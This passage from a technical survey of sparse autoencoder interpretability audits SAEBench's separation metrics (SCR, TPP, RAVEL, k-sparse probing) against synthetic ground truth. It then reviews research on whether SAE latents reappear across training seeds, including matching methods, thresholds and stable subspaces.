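| TPP, features outside the dictionary | 10 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
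| | 500 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

k-sparse probing tracked the recovered directions best. Its weakness was saturation. With 16 latents, almost every autoencoder identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their mean correlation coefficients ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test therefore can't distinguish good dictionaries from very good ones on easy tasks.

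TPP followed the control features more closely than the features the autoencoders were supposed to learn. With 10 latents removed, TPP was unrelated to how well the autoencoders recovered directions, and autoencoders whose latents fired more accurately tended to have a lower TPP.

SCR did reasonably well with 10 latents removed, but with 500 removed, better autoencoders scored lower. Chanin also tested a perfect autoencoder, with the true directions and exact strengths of the 4,096 most common features. Even with 10 latents removed, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

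The strongest evidence against SCR is that it ranks the perfect autoencoder below imperfect ones. The perfect autoencoder has a separate latent for every feature involved in the SCR tests, so no valid measure of separation should rank it lower. SCR's disagreement with the two recovery scores is weaker evidence, because neither score measures separation directly and a dictionary could arguably separate two features without matching their directions exactly.

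Removing a fixed number of latents may be part of the problem. If a dictionary stores the unwanted cue in one latent, a test that removes ten also removes nine others, which may carry information the classifier uses. A dictionary that spreads the cue over ten latents loses less. Removing 500 latents from a dictionary of 4,096 would cause much more of this unintended damage.

The evidence against TPP is less settled. Chanin repeated the tests on three altered generators, one with features active half as often, one with features active 1.5 times as often, and one with features that varied more in strength. On these, TPP with 10 latents removed correlated at 0.65 to 0.77 with the recovered directions, compared with 0.18 on the original generator, computed the same way. But each set contained only nine autoencoders, and four were deliberately broken or perfect, which makes a positive correlation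 easier to get.

SCR was inconsistent across the generators, with correlations ranging from −0.10 to 0.90 among the trained autoencoders alone. Some of this range is sampling noise, because the three altered generators had only five trained autoencoders each. Changing the batch size used to train the probes also moved SCR's correlation on the original generator from 0.79 to 0.54.

### RAVEL without a ground truth

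Chanin could not test RAVEL or automated interpretability on artificial activations, because RAVEL needs a language model that answers questions and automated interpretability needs text. Chanin gave these metrics only a coarser check, using two broken versions of a real Gemma 2 2B autoencoder. One had shuffled decoder directions, so each latent fired at the right time but added the wrong direction. The other had random weights and a threshold that kept the number of active latents about the same.

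| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| k-sparse probing, 5-dataset version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |

Chanin ran these tests on a reduced set of tasks, so the values differ from those in the noise table.

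RAVEL detects both kinds of damage. The broken versions score below 0.5, the score for an edit with no effect, probably because their reconstructions are so poor that the model loses the other attributes too. This result is only modest support for RAVEL, because SCR passes the same check and still fails with the perfect autoencoder. Distinguishing a working autoencoder from a broken one is also much easier than ranking two working ones.

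The drop in TPP from 0.046 to 0.004 is not clearly larger than the noise, since the original's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs. Shuffling the decoder doesn't change the scores for k-sparse probing and automated interpretability, because they depend only on when latents fire. A dictionary whose latents are excellent detectors but useless for editing the model would therefore score high on both.

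### What remains of the Matryoshka result

| SAEBench result for Matryoshka autoencoders | Standing after the audit |
|---|---|
| Slightly worse reconstruction | Unaffected, since reconstruction was the steadiest measure |
| Best on SCR and TPP | Rests on scores that failed the audit |
| Best on RAVEL | Rests on a steady score that no one has checked against known features |
| Least absorption | Outside the audit |
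| Best or nearly best on k-sparse probing | Rests on the noisier five-dataset version, and concerns detection more than separation |

Matryoshka autoencoders' lead on SCR is probably not noise. For the autoencoder in the noise table, SCR with 20 latents removed was 0.263, with a standard deviation of 0.008. A 30% margin on such a score is about 0.08, which is larger than the smallest reliable difference of about 0.03. But the audit casts doubt on whether a higher SCR means better separation.

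The best remaining evidence that Matryoshka autoencoders separate concepts better is their results on RAVEL and their lower rate of absorption. RAVEL tests the model's answers, while absorption is measured from which latents fire, so their agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat. The claim that separation improves with dictionary size is much weaker, because it relied mainly on SCR, and absorption got slightly worse with size even in Matryoshka autoencoders.

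### Responses and replacements

The other SAEBench authors do not appear to have published a reply. Their paper contains a partial defence, since they warned that the differences between designs were consistent only when the test removed 5 to 50 latents, and not when it removed 500. The most striking failures Chanin found were at 500. But the warning doesn't cover the low rank of the perfect autoencoder or the falling SCR of the BatchTopK autoencoders, which both occurred when the test removed 10.

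The SAEBench paper also reported an early sign of a problem with TPP. Autoencoders trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights, which has learned no concepts, had a higher TPP than autoencoders for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues advised against drawing strong conclusions from this, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy and probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with.

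Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Of the scores in the audit, Chanin found the 113-dataset version of k-sparse probing the most reliable. It is available as a software package, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, that works with most public autoencoders. However, it can't replace SCR and TPP, because it measures whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, not whether those latents also carry other concepts.

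SynthSAEBench comes closer because it compares latents with the features themselves. Decode Research's documentation describes it as a complement to tests on language models. A sparse autoencoder design that does well on it may still fail on a real model whose features are not all linear or have a different hierarchy. Of the three intervention scores, only RAVEL is left for measuring separation in a real model, and SAEBench's version covers six attributes of two kinds of entity.

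### Checks for a new score

The failures of SCR and TPP suggest what a tester should do before trusting a new separation score:

1. **Score a perfect dictionary.** On artificial data, a dictionary with the true features should come out on top.
2. **Score broken dictionaries.** Random weights and shuffled decoders show what a score looks like when there is nothing to find. Random weights still reached 0.74 on k-sparse probing.
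3. **Rank imperfect dictionaries of known quality.** The ranking should follow the truth on several artificial data sets, and it should not follow features that the dictionaries lack. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show why reconstruction can't stand in for the truth. On their artificial data, three of four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.
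4. **Repeat the scoring and the training.** Repeated scoring gives the smallest reliable difference for one autoencoder. To claim that one design is better than another, the difference between designs must also exceed the variation between training runs.
5. **Vary the arbitrary settings.** If removing 50 latents instead of 10 reverses the ranking, the score needs a rule for choosing the number.

Chanin also requires that a score rise during training. More training may make separation worse, though, so a score's failure to rise is better treated as a warning than as a reason to reject the score.

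A further check would test separation itself by replacing each of two latents in the perfect dictionary with a mixture of both, as Ma and colleagues did when they rotated a set of latents. The mixed pair can still reconstruct every activation perfectly, while separation gets worse by a known amount. A separation score should fall steadily as the mixing increases, and only for the two concepts involved.

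## Checking whether the same directions return after retraining

Two autoencoders can get the same benchmark score and still contain different latents. *Seed stability* measures whether a direction from one training run appears again after retraining from another random start. If a latent for French appears in only one run out of ten, it may reflect that run more than the network under study.

### Matching two dictionaries

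The test has five steps:

1. Train several sparse autoencoders on the same activations with the same settings. Change only the random seed, which determines the initial weights.
2. Scale every decoder direction to length one, and compute the cosine between each direction in one dictionary and each direction in another.
3. Match the latents of the two runs. Their numbering is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in the other.
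4. Count a latent as found again if its cosine with its match reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.
5. Rotate one dictionary at random and repeat the matching. The rotation preserves the angles within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the other, so any remaining matches are due to chance.

Step 3 can use either of two methods. *Many-to-one* matching gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other run, even if several latents share that neighbour. *One-to-one* matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total cosine. The two can disagree, as with these cosines:

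| | Run B, latent 1 | Run B, latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Run A, latent 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Many-to-one matching pairs both latents of run A with latent 1 of run B, and both pairs pass the threshold. One-to-one matching pairs latent 1 with latent 1 and latent 2 with latent 2, for a total of 1.3, but only the first pair passes. Run A may have split one feature into two latents. The choice of matching method seems to matter little on real dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents matched by the two methods overlapped by about 98%.

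SynthSAEBench compares latents with known features using the mean correlation coefficient, which can also compare two runs and needs no threshold. It is the average absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairs, which in the table is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. This average can differ from the share of latents above the threshold. If 60% of latents match perfectly and the rest match at 0.5, the coefficient is 0.8 but the share is 60%.

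### What a threshold of 0.7 lets through

A cosine threshold of 0.7 accepts matches up to 45.6 degrees apart. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707) in the same plane, which is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each direction has a cosine of 0.707 with its match, so both pass and stability is scored as perfect, although neither direction returned.

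If the tester ignores signs, every rotation of the pair passes the test, because any direction in a plane lies within 45 degrees of one of two perpendicular axes. In three dimensions, the cosine similarity between a direction and its best match can be as low as 0.58, so a rotation can fail.

Latents usually can't have negative strengths, so an autoencoder needs more than two of them to cover a plane. Four latents spaced 90 degrees apart are enough, and a second run can learn the same four rotated by 45 degrees. Both runs reconstruct every point of the plane perfectly, and every latent still passes the matching test, with a cosine similarity of 0.707 to the nearest latent in the other run.

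A stricter threshold, such as a cosine of 0.9, would catch this because it allows only 26 degrees between matched latents. The tester can also check whether matched latents fire together. If activations are spread evenly around a circle in the plane, the strengths of two latents 45 degrees apart correlate at only 0.59, compared with about 0.90 for two that are 20 degrees apart.

### How many latents return

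Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule than the basic test. They matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of them. Autoencoders for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

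Additional runs recovered some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Runs overlapped less when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active per token, and more when training was longer.

Latents that did not return were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and no latent in the other run closely matched it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

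In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) accept that perfect agreement is unlikely but argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard measure. Explaining latents takes a lot of work, and much of it is wasted if the next run produces different ones. Steering and unlearning also depend on the targeted latent being well defined. To show that high consistency is possible, they trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M and reached a mean correlation coefficient of 0.80.

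That figure is consistent with the 42% because it is an average over all pairs and leaves out the encoders. The dictionaries were also half the size and came from a different part of the model. The figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest coefficient. Still, random directions would score below 0.2 at this size.

Matched latents with closer directions also tended to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of their descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7. Common latents matched more closely than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest.

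An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning stable directions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations almost as well as the larger run, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched that run's latents. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

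### Subspaces that return when directions do not

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent from one reappears in the other. To estimate how often each latent reappears, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. A latent's *reappearance probability* is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own direction is at least 0.7. Roughly half the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs. Another 8–10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

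Switching off stable latents worsened reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, to test whether the matches came from anything GPT-2 had learned. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still got high interpretability scores. This control is stricter than rotating a dictionary, because rotation also removes any general tendency of both runs to favour the same region of the space.

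Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best captured the unstable directions of one run. This subspace also accurately approximated the unstable directions of other runs. They conclude that different runs often produce different directions within the same subspace, as in the example of the rotated plane.

However, these subspaces are much larger than a plane. The unstable directions effectively filled 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while an equal number of stable directions filled about 80%. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture 59% of a direction's squared length on average. The subspaces may also return simply because all the runs used the same activations, which vary more in some directions than in others.

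A synthetic experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. They note that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a language model has the same cause.

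### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of autoencoders is expensive. In Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers tried to predict which latents would return from a single run. They trained three TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M for each value of k, the number of active latents per token. A latent was stable if it had a match in both of the other runs:

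| k | Latents that fired at least 100 times | Stable latents | AUROC from six statistics | AUROC from firing frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 64% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
| 128 | 89% | 56% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 21% | 3% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

The collapse at k = 256 is partly due to latents that never fire, which made up 69% of the dictionary. But only about 16% of the remaining latents were stable. A mathematical limit may also contribute. Song and colleagues use a classical theorem under which training can recover a unique dictionary only if no two combinations of k latents produce the same activation. When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, this requires k to be at most half the number of dimensions. Activations in Pythia-70M have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 is at the limit.

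The six statistics were a latent's firing frequency, its average strength when active, its contribution to reconstruction, the length of its encoder direction, its encoder bias, and its *neighbour crowding*, which is the average cosine between its decoder direction and the ten nearest decoder directions in the same dictionary. At k = 64, a logistic regression on all six separated stable from unstable latents with an average AUROC of 0.869 over the three runs, while crowding alone reached 0.816. The task was somewhat easier than it would be in real use, because the researchers left out latents that matched in one of the other runs but not in both.

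Latents in crowded regions were more likely to return than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, since a crowded region seems to offer more ways to choose directions. They suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run has to represent, while isolated latents may arise by chance from one run's starting point.

Crowding could also help a latent pass the test without really returning, because a crowded region of the other dictionary offers more directions that might reach 0.7 by luck. Two controls argue against this:

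- The researchers rotated the other dictionary at random. No pair reached 0.7, so they labelled the closest matches as stable instead. Crowding then predicted the labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50.
- They checked whether matched latents fired on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions.

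The median of 0.90 is well above the rotated plane's 0.59, so most stable latents are probably not just different directions from a shared plane. This is consistent with what Gerasimov and colleagues found, because they studied the latents that fail to return, and a subspace with hundreds of dimensions has room for isolated directions.

The regression also worked on larger Pythia models, with an AUROC of 0.819 on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.831 for a regression trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2 small it reached 0.772, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit the new model. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing.

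All three runs received the same data in the same order, as did the runs by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, so the results measure only sensitivity to the starting weights. Lim and colleagues expect a shared order to make runs easier to match, so stability could be lower if the order also changed.

### Other measurements called stability

Several related measurements change something other than the autoencoder's seed:

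| Measurement | What changes | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Seed stability | The autoencoder's starting weights | Decoder directions |
| Alignment between networks | The network's starting weights | Responses of matched units to the same inputs |
| Shesha | Which half of the coordinates the tester uses | Distances between inputs |
| Direction drift | The network, through further training | Directions for one labelled concept |

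#### Agreement between separately trained networks

Two networks trained from different starting weights have different coordinates, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other means little. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) instead matches units by how strongly their responses to the same inputs correlate.

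Superposition can make retrained networks look less alike than they are. Suppose two networks contain the same features, but one has a separate neuron for each feature, while each neuron in the other mixes three features equally. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best correlation between matched neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Comparing the latents of perfect sparse autoencoders instead of the neurons would raise the correlation to 1.

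Longon and colleagues tested this on pairs of small networks that stored up to 64 features. With 16 or 32 neurons, agreement rose sharply when they compared latents instead of neurons. With 8 neurons it fell, possibly because the two networks had stored different features. In image classifiers, agreement rose at both tested layers of a vision transformer and at a late layer of ResNet50, but fell at an intermediate ResNet50 layer.

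The increases suggest that the networks share more features than a comparison of their neurons shows, though the researchers acknowledge that the autoencoders might create some of the agreement. Unstable autoencoders can also hide agreement. The score for two autoencoders trained on the same network would be a useful baseline, since any disagreement between them comes from the method.

#### Agreement between halves of one representation

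The Shesha score involves no retraining. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, splits the coordinates of a representation into two random halves and computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half:

**Shesha = average rank correlation between the distances in the two halves**

The average runs over 30 random splits. A score near 1 means that either half is enough to tell which inputs are similar.

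Like the factor-based scores, Shesha depends on the coordinate axes. In one example, Raju rotated a representation so that its axes followed the directions of greatest variance. The Shesha score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, although the rotation left every distance in the full representation unchanged.

A high Shesha score is not evidence of separation, because a code that copies every factor into many coordinates scores high. A well-disentangled code can score low because, when each independent factor has its own coordinate, the two halves of the coordinates contain different factors and tend to give different similarities between inputs.

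#### Drift during further training

A direction found in one version of a model may no longer be the right one after further training. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In each version, Nabi estimated a direction that separates 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions. Probes separated the two groups perfectly in both versions, but the average cosine between the two versions' probe directions was only 0.445, and it was 0.453 for directions computed from class means.

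A probe trained on the original model could therefore fail on the new one even though the information is still there. But it is unclear what concept these directions represent, because a classifier using only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.991. The probe result also lacks a baseline comparison between probes trained on the same model. Those might differ too, because many directions separate the groups when there are 400 examples and 1,024 dimensions.

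*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) describes a measure that could supply this baseline. To compute it, one refits a linear discriminant on random subsets of the data and averages the absolute cosine between each resulting direction and the direction from the full data. If that average is near 1, a cosine of 0.445 between two versions of a model indicates a real change.

The same paper also measures drift without labels. It computes the distances between inputs in each of two models, then subtracts the rank correlation between the two sets of distances from 1. Across 23 pairs of language models before and after instruction tuning, the average drift was 25.1%, compared with 12.9% for CKA, a common measure of similarity. The two percentages are on different scales, so the larger one doesn't by itself show greater sensitivity. Raju attributes the difference to Shesha's dependence on the axes,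 but this drift measure uses all the coordinates at once, so rotating either model's representation would leave it unchanged.

### Is the method or the representation to blame?

When a direction does not return, the autoencoder may have missed it even though the network uses it, or the network may use a subspace in which no direction is special. For example, Engels and colleagues found weekdays arranged in a circle, and any two perpendicular axes describe the plane of that circle equally well.

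Ghosh and colleagues list four conditions under which an autoencoder trained on part of the data will eventually find the same directions as one trained on all of it. Both must have the same training objective, there must be enough data for sampling errors to vanish, training must reach the best solution, and only one set of directions can be the best solution. If there is too little data or training misses the best solution, the method is at fault. If several sets of directions are equally good solutions, it is harder to tell what is at fault, because directions that the network treats differently can score equally well on the objective.

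The method clearly causes some of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several designs on the same GPT-2 activations:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

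JumpReLU reconstructed the activations as well as TopK with 80 active latents but had a third as many unstable latents. The network was the same, so the difference must come from the autoencoders.

Experiments with known features also show that directions may exist even if only their subspace returns after retraining. Song and colleagues gave autoencoders 160 latents for 80 true features. The mean correlation coefficient with the true features was 0.95, but the coefficient between runs was only 0.77 because the spare latents could differ from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues created 20 features with definite directions in a plane, but different autoencoders learned different directions there.

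There is also some evidence, though weaker, for subspaces without preferred directions. The weekday circle shows that they can occur. About 8% of the TopK latents for GPT-2 were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training, but that could equally be a lasting defect of TopK. Nobody has measured how much of the instability in a language model comes from features like the circle.

A more stable design isn't necessarily more accurate. Principal component analysis finds the same directions every time on the same data, as long as their variances differ, but those directions may not match anything the network uses. Sparse autoencoders can also repeat the same mistake across runs. Their training favours absorption, so every run might assign the first letter of "short" to a latent for that word.

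The arrangement of activations inside an unstable subspace could help decide between the two explanations. If the activations cluster along a few directions, the autoencoder has missed those directions. If they spread evenly, as around a circle, there may be no further directions to find. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a version of this check on their synthetic data. They selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of the stable latents, and grouped what remained into clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the original latents had been. However, the number of features had to be set in advance, and a tester doesn't know that number for a language model.
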